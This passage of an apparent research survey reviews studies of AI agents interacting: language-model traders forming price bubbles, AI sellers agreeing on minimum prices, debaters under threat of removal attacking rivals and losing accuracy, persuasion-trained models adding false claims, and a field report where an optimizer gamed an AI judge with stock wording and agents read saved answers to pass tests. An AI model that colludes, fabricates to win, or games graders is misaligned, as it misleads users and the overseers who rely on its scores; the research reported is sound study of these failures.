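Another way to stop a shared tendency from strengthening itself is to collect the model's votes before training and keep them fixed. Shafayat and colleagues found that this made training more stable and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues' findings were less favourable. After 20 steps, the original model's votes were right almost as often as the current model's (33% against 35%), but they provided only 63% of the gold part of the update, compared with 98% for the current model's.

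These results are compatible. The model probably learns less per step from fixed votes, but they also remove the reward for answering 0 to everything, because the old votes don't change to match. With fresh votes, that reward remains unless something outside the model, such as a program that checks calculations, influences the result.

Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail much sooner on subjects with widespread misconceptions, because the model would make related mistakes on many questions from the start. Their experiments used only mathematics, where the wrong answers had little in common.

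## Simulations: AI traders, sellers and debaters facing other AIs

Traders, sellers and debaters see the results of each other's choices and can change their behaviour in response, unlike the samples of a model that trains on its own votes. Researchers study this in simulations, usually with a fundamental value that they set themselves, so they can measure how far a group of agents drifts from it. In most of these simulations, the agents are existing models that read a description of the game and try to do well, without being trained on the payoff.

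### A market that pays for predicting the price

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a 2008 laboratory experiment by the economist Cars Hommes and colleagues, with language models in place of people. Six agents each advise a pension fund, and their only job is to forecast the price of a share over 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 per period, and money in the bank earns 5%, so the share is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The price in each period is

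price = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

High forecasts raise the price because they make the funds buy more. The agents know the dividend, the interest rate and the past prices, but they don't know this formula or how many other agents there are. In each period an agent earns

1,300 − 26.5 × (its forecast − the price)²

or nothing once its error reaches 7. The share's true value affects these earnings only through the price.

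If all six agents steadily forecast 100, the price is 103 ÷ 1.05 = 98.1, so each agent is off by 1.9 and earns about 93% of the maximum. If one agent correctly works out that the share is worth 60 and forecasts 60, the price falls to 91.7. That agent is off by 31.7 and earns nothing. The other five also earn nothing, because they are off by about 8.3. The agent that forecast 60 would have done best by forecasting 97.7, because the price would then also have been 97.7 and it would have earned the full 1,300.

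In general, an agent's best forecast is

0.943 × (average of the others' forecasts) + 0.057 × 60

This is the best-action rule of the Morris–Shin model with a coordination weight of about 0.94. The pull toward 60 is weak. If every agent kept switching to the best reply to the others' last forecasts, the group would need about twelve rounds to halve its distance from 60.

A rising price can easily overcome that pull. Suppose the price goes from 60 to 62 and every agent expects it to keep rising by 2 per period. The agents have to forecast two periods beyond the last price they have seen, so they forecast 66, which makes the next price 65.7. If they keep extending the latest rise in this way, the next prices are 72.5, 84.9 and 107.2. Each forecast is too low because the rise is accelerating. An agent that expects the acceleration earns more than one that assumes a constant rise, and its higher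 forecast pushes the price up further. The rise has to end eventually because the experiment accepts no forecast above 1,000, a limit the agents discover only when they try to exceed it.

Agents can forecast prices without error during a bubble until the price reaches the limit. If they all expect the price's excess over 60 to grow by exactly 5% per period, it does, and every agent earns the maximum. Economists call this a rational bubble.

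### Fifteen models compared with people

Saxena and colleagues ran markets with six copies of the same model. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table gives the results for nine of the fifteen models and for the people in the 2008 experiment.

| Forecasters | Runs | Runs with a bubble | Average price | Average peak price |
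|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100% | 430 | 913 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100% | 425 | 954 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100% | 255 | 919 |
| People | 6 | 83% | 204 | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40% | 187 | 428 |
| o3 | 6 | 100% | 145 | 810 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0% | 76 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0% | 60 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0% | 61 | 61 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 6 | 0% | 60 | 60 |

Ten of the fifteen models never formed a bubble. Three (GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini) forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. With the other seven, the price stayed near 60, but at least 79% of the agents made systematically biased forecasts. For four of the five models that formed bubbles, most bubbles grew measurably faster than a rational bubble would, as did most bubbles formed by humans.

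Qwen3-14B resembled people most closely, though prices in its bubbles rose faster and fell more slowly. They took about 7 periods to peak and about 9 more to lose half their peak value, compared with about 16 and 3 periods in bubbles among people.

Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability, which can extrapolate an accelerating trend but don't settle on the share's true value. These models must also be willing to make aggressive forecasts. The researchers tested part of this explanation by switching off Qwen3-14B's written reasoning. The model formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it. When they left reasoning off but suggested methods such as quadratic and exponential models, bubbles formed in 52% of another 40 runs.

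Several models had only six runs, which is few for comparing models. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied simpler games in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* and found that the number of differences they could detect between models levelled off only at about 150 repeats. Six runs are enough to distinguish a model that always forms bubbles from one that never does, but the exact rates are uncertain. A model that formed bubbles only 61% of the time would still form them in all six runs about once in twenty sets of six.

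When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could also identify the 2008 paper, though none of them knew how high its bubbles went. Recognizing the paper may have helped some of them settle on 60, but it can't be the whole explanation, since o3 recognized it and still formed a bubble every time.

### Six different models in one market

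The outcome was much harder to predict when the six agents were different models. Saxena and colleagues combined two models that always formed bubbles by themselves (Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think), two that never did but made biased forecasts, and two that forecast 60 or close to it (GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash). They ran this market 50 times, changing only the random seed.

Bubbles formed in 52% of the runs. In 30% the price hardly moved, and in the remaining 18% it was unstable but stayed too low to count as a bubble. In 12% of all runs, the first 25 periods were fairly calm and a bubble formed later, so early calm did not guarantee stability. The results still varied when the researchers made the models' outputs less random. Bubbles formed in 41% and 55% of runs at two lower randomness settings, but none of them formed late.

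The price rose well above 660 in some of these runs, so the two models that forecast 60 when grouped with copies of themselves must have forecast other numbers there. If both had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed 660, even with the other four agents forecasting the 1,000 limit.

Saxena and colleagues studied how they changed by putting one of them in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both first forecast 60 but switched to following the trend when those forecasts earned too little. The table shows earnings per period, out of a possible 1,300, and the average shape of the first bubble.

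| Sixth agent | Its earnings | Earnings of each Qwen | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to lose half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 536 | 388 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 406 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| A sixth Qwen3-14B | – | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

GPT-5 Mini moved gradually, at first blending the trend with its own estimate of the share's value. It made the bubbles slower but earned less than the Qwens. Gemini-3-Flash soon began to predict what the other agents would forecast and based its own forecast on that. It earned 38% more than the Qwens in its market, and the bubbles became sharper. Its written reasoning sometimes cited the price formula, which the instructions didn't include, so it also had an advantage in information.

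Both models were right to switch, given their payoff. An agent that keeps forecasting 60 among five trend-followers earns nothing for being right about the share's value. We can learn little from the calm markets of six Geminis about how Gemini would behave elsewhere, because forecasting 60 was also the most profitable choice as long as the other five agents did the same.

Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture of six models, and markets with five Qwens and one other agent formed bubbles every time. Their results show that a mixed market can be unpredictable, but not how common that is.

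### Why earlier AI traders looked steadier than people

Several earlier studies concluded that AI traders are steadier than human ones. The best documented, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), used a market in which agents bought and sold shares for 30 periods. A share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1, cash earned 5%, and at the end the experimenters bought back every share for 14, which was also its fundamental value. The agents in each market were 20 copies of one model.

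The average squared distance between the price and 14 was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.8 for GPT-4o. It was 26 for GPT-3.5, the worst of the six models, and 430 for the average price in 19 human markets. When Henning and colleagues put all six models into one market, the price stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third that peaked lower than in the human markets.

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran a 20-period version of this market with 14 models and found a much wider range. The average squared distance was 0.001 for DeepSeek V3, 106 for GPT-4o Mini and 114 for Llama 3.1 70B. The newer Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.05, so two versions of one model can behave very differently. The earlier impression of steadiness evidently came partly from the choice of models. But even the worst of these scores is well below the 430 that Henning and colleagues measured for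 people. In the forecasting market, by contrast, some models mispriced the share more than people did.

The payoffs may explain some of this difference. In the trading market, when a share worth 14 trades at 20, it pays an average dividend of 0.7 per period, while 20 in cash earns 1.0. An agent that knows the share's value can therefore profit by selling, whatever the others believe, unless it expects an even higher price later. The buy-back at 14 also gives agents a reason to price shares near their value, whereas the forecasting market doesn't reward them for knowing what a share is worth. The payoffs can't explain everything, since GPT-4o Mini mispriced shares badly in the trading market but formed no bubbles in the forecasting one, and a model's record in one market seems to be a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

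Ouyang and Sui also asked their agents for forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy. The agents' forecast of the return over the next ten periods rose by about 0.6 percentage points for each percentage point the price had risen in the latest period, even though the asset's fundamental value never changed. The agents traded on these forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do. During bubbles, some wrote openly in their notes about riding the bubble. Instructions made the bubbles smaller when they discouraged such habits and larger when they encouraged them.

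In markets split evenly between two models, pairing GPT-4o Mini with DeepSeek V3 gave much better prices than GPT-4o Mini produced alone. Some other pairs did about as badly as the worse model did alone, so adding accurate traders doesn't reliably correct a market.

Prices can stop tracking costs even without a bubble. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a game in which three to eight AI sellers with the same wholesale cost each set a price and try to maximize their own profit. In the textbook version of this game, sellers undercut one another until the price is close to cost. When the AI sellers had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the experimenters removed all direct communication, the sellers still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

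### Guessing what other AIs will guess

Gemini-3-Flash profited by reasoning about the other forecasters. The game of guessing two-thirds of the average tests this skill alone, because the best guess depends only on what the other players guess. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, gave the game to 28 models. Each model answered 50 times for each of three kinds of opponent: humans, other AI models, and "AI models like you".

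Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AIs than against humans. Their median guess was 20 against humans, which is the right answer if the average is 30, and 0 against other AIs, which is the answer that unlimited reasoning leads to. Twelve of the 21 typically guessed 0 against both kinds of AI opponent. Most of the seven models that didn't adjust sensibly were older or smaller. Against every opponent, GPT-3.5 Turbo typically guessed 50, Claude 3 Haiku 33 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.

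Kim interprets the adjustment as a form of self-awareness. A simpler explanation is that the models had read about the game, including the well-known results for people. Each model also answered a prompt without playing anyone, so the guesses show what the models expected of other AIs. If all 28 models had played one another, the average guess would have been roughly 9 and the winning number roughly 6, so the models that guessed 0 overestimated the other models.

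Some people also play differently against AI. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that those who did were disproportionately strong strategic reasoners. The study identified the strong reasoners using a two-player version of the game, in which the lower number always wins.

Deeper reasoning improves agents' accuracy only if it leads them toward the truth. In the forecasting market, agents arrive at the true value, 60, if they all reason far enough, but in the Morris–Shin model, deeper reasoning makes them rely more heavily on the public signal, even if their private signals are better.

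### Competing for simulated customers, voters and readers

The traders and guessers saw their own payoffs or knew the payoff rules. Members of an audience, by contrast, have to choose between messages without knowing which one is accurate. El and Zou trained models on such choices in sales, elections and social media.

Each task starts from a real document: an Amazon product description, the biography of a candidate for the US Congress, or a news article. The model writes two messages about it. GPT-4o mini plays twenty people with different short biographies, who each comment on the messages and pick the one they prefer. Training then makes the model more likely to write the winning message. In text feedback, the version with the larger average gains, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments. El and Zou trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each on 1,024 new documents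 per task. The prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

The trained models beat their original versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons. Another model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for falsehoods and other faults. The table gives the share of messages with each fault before and after training with text feedback, followed by the relative change.

| Fault | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% (+40%) | 2.3% → 2.6% (+14%) |
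| False claims in election messages | 5.7% → 7.2% (+27%) | 5.1% → 6.4% (+26%) |
| Populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% (+12%) | 23.0% → 25.0% (+8%) |
| False claims in social media posts | 1.7% → 4.8% (+189%) | 7.8% → 5.5% (−29%) |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% (+16%) | 1.0% → 1.4% (+40%) |

The paper's abstract leads with relative increases. The 189% increase is also substantial in absolute terms, from about 17 false posts in 1,024 to about 49. Qwen's 40% rise in misrepresentation is from about 9 sales pitches to 13, which could easily be chance. El and Zou repeated the checks three times, but this only reduces the noise from the checker. On social media, Llama became both more truthful and more popular, so the trade-off isn't universal.

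Some of the faults were small inventions. The trained version of Qwen or Llama might make up a detail that the original left out, such as the material of a watch case. In one post about a bombing, the article's "at least 78" deaths became 80. The simulated readers saw only the two messages, not the article, so they could not detect or penalize made-up details, which may have made the messages more vivid. On a small sample labeled by humans, the checker missed two of ten misrepresentations and four of ten cases of unsafe encouragement.

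El and Zou repeated the study with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by biographies. The average gains in popularity were at least as large as with the first audience. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, by an average of 18% and 19% respectively. False claims in election messages did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The evidence for a general decline in honesty is therefore weaker than it was with the first audience alone, though the results for populism are consistent.

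### What a simulated audience can stand in for

A simulated audience can show which way a particular reward pushes a particular model, at little cost and without exposing anyone to false election messages. In one case it also predicted people's preferences well. The Llama model trained on simulated customers gained 5.9 percentage points with them and 6.2 with real people. El and Zou point out that simulation may be even more realistic in markets where AI assistants do the buying, because the real audience is also a language model.

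The human test covered only sales, so nobody knows whether real voters or readers would have preferred the trained models' messages. Participants also only chose between two descriptions. They didn't buy a product, find out that the case isn't silicone, and send it back. Real customers have reviews and refunds, and real voters hear from the other candidate and the press. El and Zou acknowledge that real users could draw on outside knowledge to penalize made-up claims. A simulation without these corrections may overstate the benefit of making false claims.

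Twenty personas played by a single model are much less varied than twenty real people. If GPT-4o mini rates a certain style highly, all twenty personas may do the same, and adding more personas won't remove that shared error. El and Zou suggest that their simulated audience may have favoured messages written in its own style. The results changed when the audience was described differently, which is a reason to repeat such studies with several audience models.

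The same caution applies to simulated traders. Qwen3-14B produced bubbles as often as the 2008 participants did, but anyone relying on it would have been misled about how quickly the bubbles burst.

### Writing for an AI that ranks

Simulated ranking contests replace the twenty customers with a single AI that ranks documents. *CHASE* (2026) followed a population of writers over 20 rounds, in which GPT-5.4-mini rewrote documents to rank higher with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which stayed the same throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 separately judged the documents' quality. The features that ranked well became a poorer guide to quality over time. This happened across six subject areas, though the size and course of the changes varied a lot. Because the measure of quality was also an AI's opinion, the study shows that two AIs' judgments diverged. Concluding that the rankings became a poorer guide to actual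 quality requires assuming that Claude Haiku 4.5, which the documents were not written for, was closer to the truth.

A model can learn to win such contests from the ranker's feedback alone. *RLRF* (2025) trained AI writers this way, and they consistently beat untrained ones in repeated contests. These wins don't show whether the documents became more useful.

Writers who lose ranking contests tend to imitate the winners, which makes their documents more alike. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) notes that earlier work has found this among people, among AI writers, and in contests between the two. It also cites evidence that AI rankers favour text written by AI. Together, these effects could leave a ranker choosing between near-copies that all match its preferences. The sellers' descriptions converged in a similar way in the market that Tang and colleagues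 built.

### Debates with only one winner

Debaters also write for a judge, but they can read and attack one another's answers. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma et al., 2025) compared an ordinary group discussion with one in which the agents learned that only one of them could win and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". The agents were Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. In some versions, a separate judge model scored the proposals after each round and advised the agents how to improve them.

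The researchers measured accuracy on research questions with known answers. For open-ended tasks, they broke each answer into separate claims, searched the web for evidence, and had a model judge how many of the claims were true.

| Task and measure | Ordinary discussion | Competition | Competition with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions: accuracy | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Open research proposals: factuality | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
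| Persuasive essays: factuality | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Competition lowered all three scores, most of all where there was no agreed answer. The agents also praised their own work more, used more alarming language and attacked their rivals. On the persuasive essays, the share of debates that drifted off topic rose from 15% to 81%.

The fair judge made the agents calmer in every task. It also made the open-ended answers more factual, although they were still less factual than without competition. But on the research questions, accuracy fell by half again. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the agents converge too early and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. Their measure may have contributed, because it counted a response as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere, which favours responses that mention several possibilities. A developer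 who monitored only the agents' manners would have wrongly concluded that the judge had improved the research debates.

When a judge favoured particular agents regardless of what they wrote, the debaters flattered it more. The agents became less combative when they voted on one another's proposals, and their votes seemed to depend mainly on quality. But as the rounds went on and more agents were eliminated, they increasingly criticized rivals to protect themselves.

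These agents competed because a prompt told them to. Training agents with a reward for competing could have stronger or weaker effects. The prompt's wording was also extreme, so the experiment is better evidence about high-pressure contests than about debate in general.

A group of AI agents can choose the wrong answer even when they aren't competing. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts given to all four agents favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts of its own that together favoured the right one. The agents discussed the question and then voted. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 were right about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin.

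## Field reports and audits: AI judging AI output in use

AI systems now choose which web pages to cite, which products to buy and which job applicants to shortlist, and other AI systems write a growing share of the pages, listings and applications. Judge exploitation could happen here as it does in training. It requires that someone wants a favorable verdict from an AI, that someone optimizes for that verdict, and that true quality stalls or falls while the verdicts improve. Most well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show only one or two of these conditions, usually because nobody measured true quality.

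Audits and field reports also differ in what they can prove. In an audit, researchers change one thing, such as who wrote a product description, and keep everything else the same, so they can tell what caused a change in the verdict. A field report describes what happened in a system people were using, where many things usually changed at once, so it seldom shows why. Some researchers use "audit" for studies that only observe a system, which are field reports in this sense.

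### Do AI judges prefer text written by AI?

In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) ran an audit modelled on studies of hiring discrimination. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write new advertisements for 109 products from a shopping site and new abstracts for 100 scientific papers. Several models then chose between the human-written and the AI-written version. Both texts described the same product or paper, so only the writing could affect the choice. Each pair appeared twice, once in each order. Research assistants also compared the texts without knowing who had written them.

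| Who chose | Chose GPT-4's advertisement | Chose GPT-4's abstract |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87–88% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 | 89–90% | 70% |
| Llama 3 70B | 79–89% | 82% |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 53–56% | 52% |
| Research assistants | 28% | 60% |

The ranges come from two ways of prompting GPT-4 to write the advertisements. The models' choices of advertisements clearly differed from the assistants'. The result for abstracts is inconclusive, as Laurito and colleagues acknowledge, because people also preferred GPT-4's versions. Excluding assistants who had no preference raises the human figure for abstracts to 65%, not far below GPT-4's 77%. The human comparison was also small, and the assistants weren't real shoppers.

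Some search systems have a similar preference. Many use neural retrievers, networks that score how well a passage matches a query. Earlier studies found that these can rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with nearly the same meaning. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) traces this to the training data. Passages labelled relevant differed from the others in fluency and in how specific their wording was, and AI-written text differed from human text in the same ways. A retriever could therefore learn to favour AI text even if nobody intended it to.

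Other systems don't show this preference. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) found that older retrievers, which match keywords, favour human-written documents when a person wrote the query. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), an AI judge of relevance showed no strong preference for passages rewritten by a model from its own family. Style may matter less when deciding whether a passage answers a question than when choosing between two advertisements for the same product.

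### Search engines that cite AI-written pages

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to four AI search engines. They ran an AI-text detector on 19,154 of the pages the engines cited and classified about 16% as AI-written. The share was 7.3% for ChatGPT, 9.4% for Perplexity, 14.7% for Gemini and 27.8% for Copilot. The true figures may be higher, because the detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written.

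These numbers show how common AI-written sources are, but not whether the engines prefer them. If 16% of the relevant pages on the web are AI-written, an engine with no preference would cite them 16% of the time. *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries* (Kakimov, Tan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring a preference by studying Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its results, on questions where bad advice could harm someone's health or finances. The summaries cited AI-written pages more often than human-written ones, even after the researchers controlled for search rank. Most of the difference came from cited pages that were not among the retrieved search results. The researchers did not vary who wrote a page, so other explanations remain possible, such as AI-written pages answering common questions more directly.

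A preference for AI text does not necessarily mean worse sources, either. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the sites cited in the summaries were more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results, although 29.8% of the cited sites did not appear on that page. This finding concerns the reputation of whole sites, and a reputable site can still publish a bad page.

Website owners are trying to win these citations through generative engine optimization, which means rewriting a page so that AI-generated answers mention it more often. It may not work very well yet. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which most such methods were ineffective or harmful, while conventional search optimization still worked. None of these studies follows pages over time to see whether they become less accurate as their owners try to get cited. The *CHASE* simulation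 did follow documents over time, but it used another AI's judgment to measure their quality.

### Shopping agents and rewritten listings

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested how AI agents choose products in a mock online shop. An agent saw a page with eight products of one kind, such as staplers or toothpaste, and bought one. The researchers recorded 200 purchases with the products in shuffled positions. They then showed an AI seller the page and each product's share of sales, and asked it to improve one product's description without inventing features. They repeated the 200 purchases with the same shuffles, so only the new description could explain a consistent change in sales.

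Rewriting one product's description raised its share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. In 18 of the 24 combinations of buyer and product category, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. In the other six, it ranged from 9 to almost 24 points.

In this experiment, an AI seller did optimize for the choices of AI buyers, though it had only one attempt and no competitor responded. The experiment did not measure whether the buyers chose worse products. The rewritten description may have drawn their attention to a good product they had overlooked. Tang and colleagues could check for this in their software market because they knew which tools worked.

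Allouah and colleagues ran some tests with a known right answer. In one, the products were identical except that one was rated 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. Random choice would have failed 87.5% of the time, so the agents used the ratings, but not reliably.

The agents also reacted strongly to signals from the shop. An "Overall Pick" badge, which the researchers assigned at random, would raise a product's chance of selection from 10% to 20% with GPT-4.1, 24% with Claude and 43% with Gemini. On a site that gave such badges to its bestsellers, the agents' purchases would help decide which products kept them, much as in the popularity loops described earlier.

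### Résumés written and screened by the same model

The largest effects come from hiring. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, used 2,245 real résumés from before language models were widely used. A model read each résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new one within set length limits. The same model then compared its summary with the original and picked the stronger. Both summaries described the same person, so an ideal screener would have had no reason to prefer either one.

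The paper reports that five large models would pick their own summaries 67 to 82 percentage points more often than human-written ones, after controls for length, tone, grammar and how well the summary matched the rest of the résumé. This means that the models would choose their own summary 84% to 91% of the time over a human-written one that scored the same on those measures.

Such controls can't capture everything that makes writing good, so Xu and colleagues also recruited 18 people to judge a sample of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries when the human judges thought the human-written one was better. Differences in writing quality therefore probably don't explain the whole effect, although each comparison relied on only three people, who judged 30 pairs each.

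It's less clear that the models favour their *own* writing. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and with human judgments as the standard of quality, no model showed a significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. Much of the bias against human applicants may therefore be a general preference for AI-written summaries. If so, applicants could benefit from using any capable model, without having to guess which one the employer uses.

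The researchers simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the practical effect. Each pool had five candidates, and each candidate was entered twice, once with a human-written summary and once with a summary written by the screening model. The model then picked four of the ten entries. Entries with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting.

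Adding two much smaller models to the screening and taking a majority vote among the three cut GPT-4o's bias from 82% to 30%. But the smaller models had little preference either way, and two random voters would have achieved most of that reduction, cutting the bias to 41%. A less biased panel also isn't necessarily better at recognizing good candidates.

In the main experiment, the models saw only the summaries, while a real screening system would also see a candidate's jobs and qualifications. The study therefore probably overstates how much a summary matters when candidates differ in those respects. Applicants use AI to write résumés, but the study has no evidence that they tailor those résumés to a particular screening model. It also can't show whether employers end up with worse staff, which would require following the people hired and comparing their work.

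### AI-written papers and AI-assisted reviews

Scientific reviewing shows how easily real differences in quality can look like favouritism. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, analyzed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three large machine-learning conferences. They classified a text as AI-assisted if its vocabulary suggested that a language model had written more than 15% of it. These are the average ratings at one of the conferences, ICLR, in 2024 and 2025:

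| | Human review | AI-assisted review |
|---|---|---|
| Human paper | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviewers scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than human reviewers did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like a bonus for AI writing, and controlling for subject area hardly changed it.

The bonus mostly disappeared when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, it was only 0.10 points, with weak evidence that it was above zero (p = 0.058). Among accepted papers, they found no significant bonus. AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient toward weak papers by 0.4 to 0.5 points, whether or not the papers were AI-assisted. AI-assisted papers were more often weak, making up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group and 2.2% of the highest.

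The first estimate was evidently much too high, but slight favouritism is still possible. Each quality group contained between 29 and 173 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a modest effect, and one analysis found a bonus for papers of middling quality.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews on its own. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. This alone can create the appearance of favouritism. If a reviewer gives every paper 6.5, a paper that people rate at 4 gains 2.5 points, while one they rate at 5 gains only 1.5. If AI-assisted papers are more common among those rated at 4, the reviewer will seem to favour them despite treating all papers alike. Even if reviews like these are impartial, they are useless for telling good papers from bad ones. The human reviewers who used AI did better, presumably because they changed or ignored some of its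 suggestions.

Leniency varies between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". So did 21 of 50 reviews by a Qwen model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people.

*LLM-REVal* (2025) is less reassuring. In its simulation, AI reviewers gave higher scores to AI-written papers. The researchers picked the 15 pairs of papers on similar topics with the largest gaps in score and asked people to compare them. People preferred the human-written paper in 56.7% of cases and the AI-written one in 33.3%. Because the pairs were chosen for their large gaps, the result shows that AI reviewers can be badly wrong but not how often. The simulation also used papers written by AI, while many of the AI-assisted papers at the conferences may have had only help with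 wording.

It's also doubtful that authors at real conferences are optimizing for an AI's verdict. They want acceptance, which people still decide, and human reviews agreed with the final decisions slightly more often than AI-assisted ones did (78% against 74%). Earlier studies showed that instructions placed in a paper's text can change an AI reviewer's verdict, so authors could optimize for AI reviewers. The conference data don't show whether they have, or whether papers have become worse as a result.

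### An optimizer that learned the judge's vocabulary

The clearest case of judge exploitation in use comes from a September 2026 field report, *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). It describes several months of running self-improving agents, mainly to review contracts and check them against company policies. A separate model repeatedly rewrites an agent's instructions and keeps the versions that score best, but the agent's underlying network doesn't change.

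A human reviewer had recorded whether each contract clause broke the rules, which words were at fault, and why. An AI judge then compared the agent's explanation with the reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain standard terms, so the optimizer had the agent begin every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding faulty clauses.

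This case meets all three conditions: the AI's verdict was the target, a program was optimizing for it, and human labels showed no improvement in the underlying work. A typical run also lasted only about five rounds of rewriting, while exploitation in Wang and colleagues' training experiments took dozens or hundreds of steps. An optimizer that can read its failures and reason about them may find a judge's weakness much sooner than one that relies on trial and error.

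The jump to 80% may still exaggerate how much undeserved credit the agent gained. Wahi describes a correct explanation that the judge marked as failing because it lacked an expected phrase. If that was common, some of the original explanations already deserved the passes that the added vocabulary got them. The policy-checking tests were also small, with at most 19 cases each, and the pass rates come from single runs.

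The same report shows that a small test can overstate a judge's accuracy. In a separate task, a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning, its ratings exactly matched the reference labels for 80% of a subset of 15 directories, but for only 51.9% of all 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched 16 of the other 39, or 41%.

However, senior engineers scored only 15 of the directories. Another model, tuned to imitate their scores, labelled the other 39. Some of the disagreement may come from that model's errors, and the 51.9% mostly measures how well one AI agreed with another. The judge did make serious mistakes by human standards. For example, it gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a program that would run out of memory under sustained use, while an expert gave the program 1.

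Some of the worst failures came from a default score, a wrong label and exposed answers, and had little to do with the judge's opinions. In an early version, the optimizer replaced all of a judge's scoring instructions with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, so the software recorded a 3 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because a constant 3 was closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings had been. Checked answers are useful only if the check is right and the agent can't read them in advance. In one case, a software bug had marked a faulty contract as acceptable, and the optimizer deleted correct tax rules from the agent's instructions to match the wrong label. In another, agents that could open files found saved answers and scored 47 out of 47 on a test where they scored 68% without them.

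This field report covers one engineer's systems, so it is good evidence that such failures happen, but it can't show how common they are. It also includes no comparison with a different judge. Wahi proposes fixes that let mechanical checks override the AI judge.

### A leaderboard based on human votes

A better-known case from April 2025 involved human judges instead of an AI judge. LMArena ranks language models by asking visitors to vote for the better of two answers. Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that briefly ranked second (Ferrara, 2026, *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*), but released a different version to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the submission was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, tightened its rules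 and tested the public version, which ranked below several older models.

Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the rules did not specifically forbid customized models and that Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". Readers could not tell from the label that the ranked model was unavailable for download.

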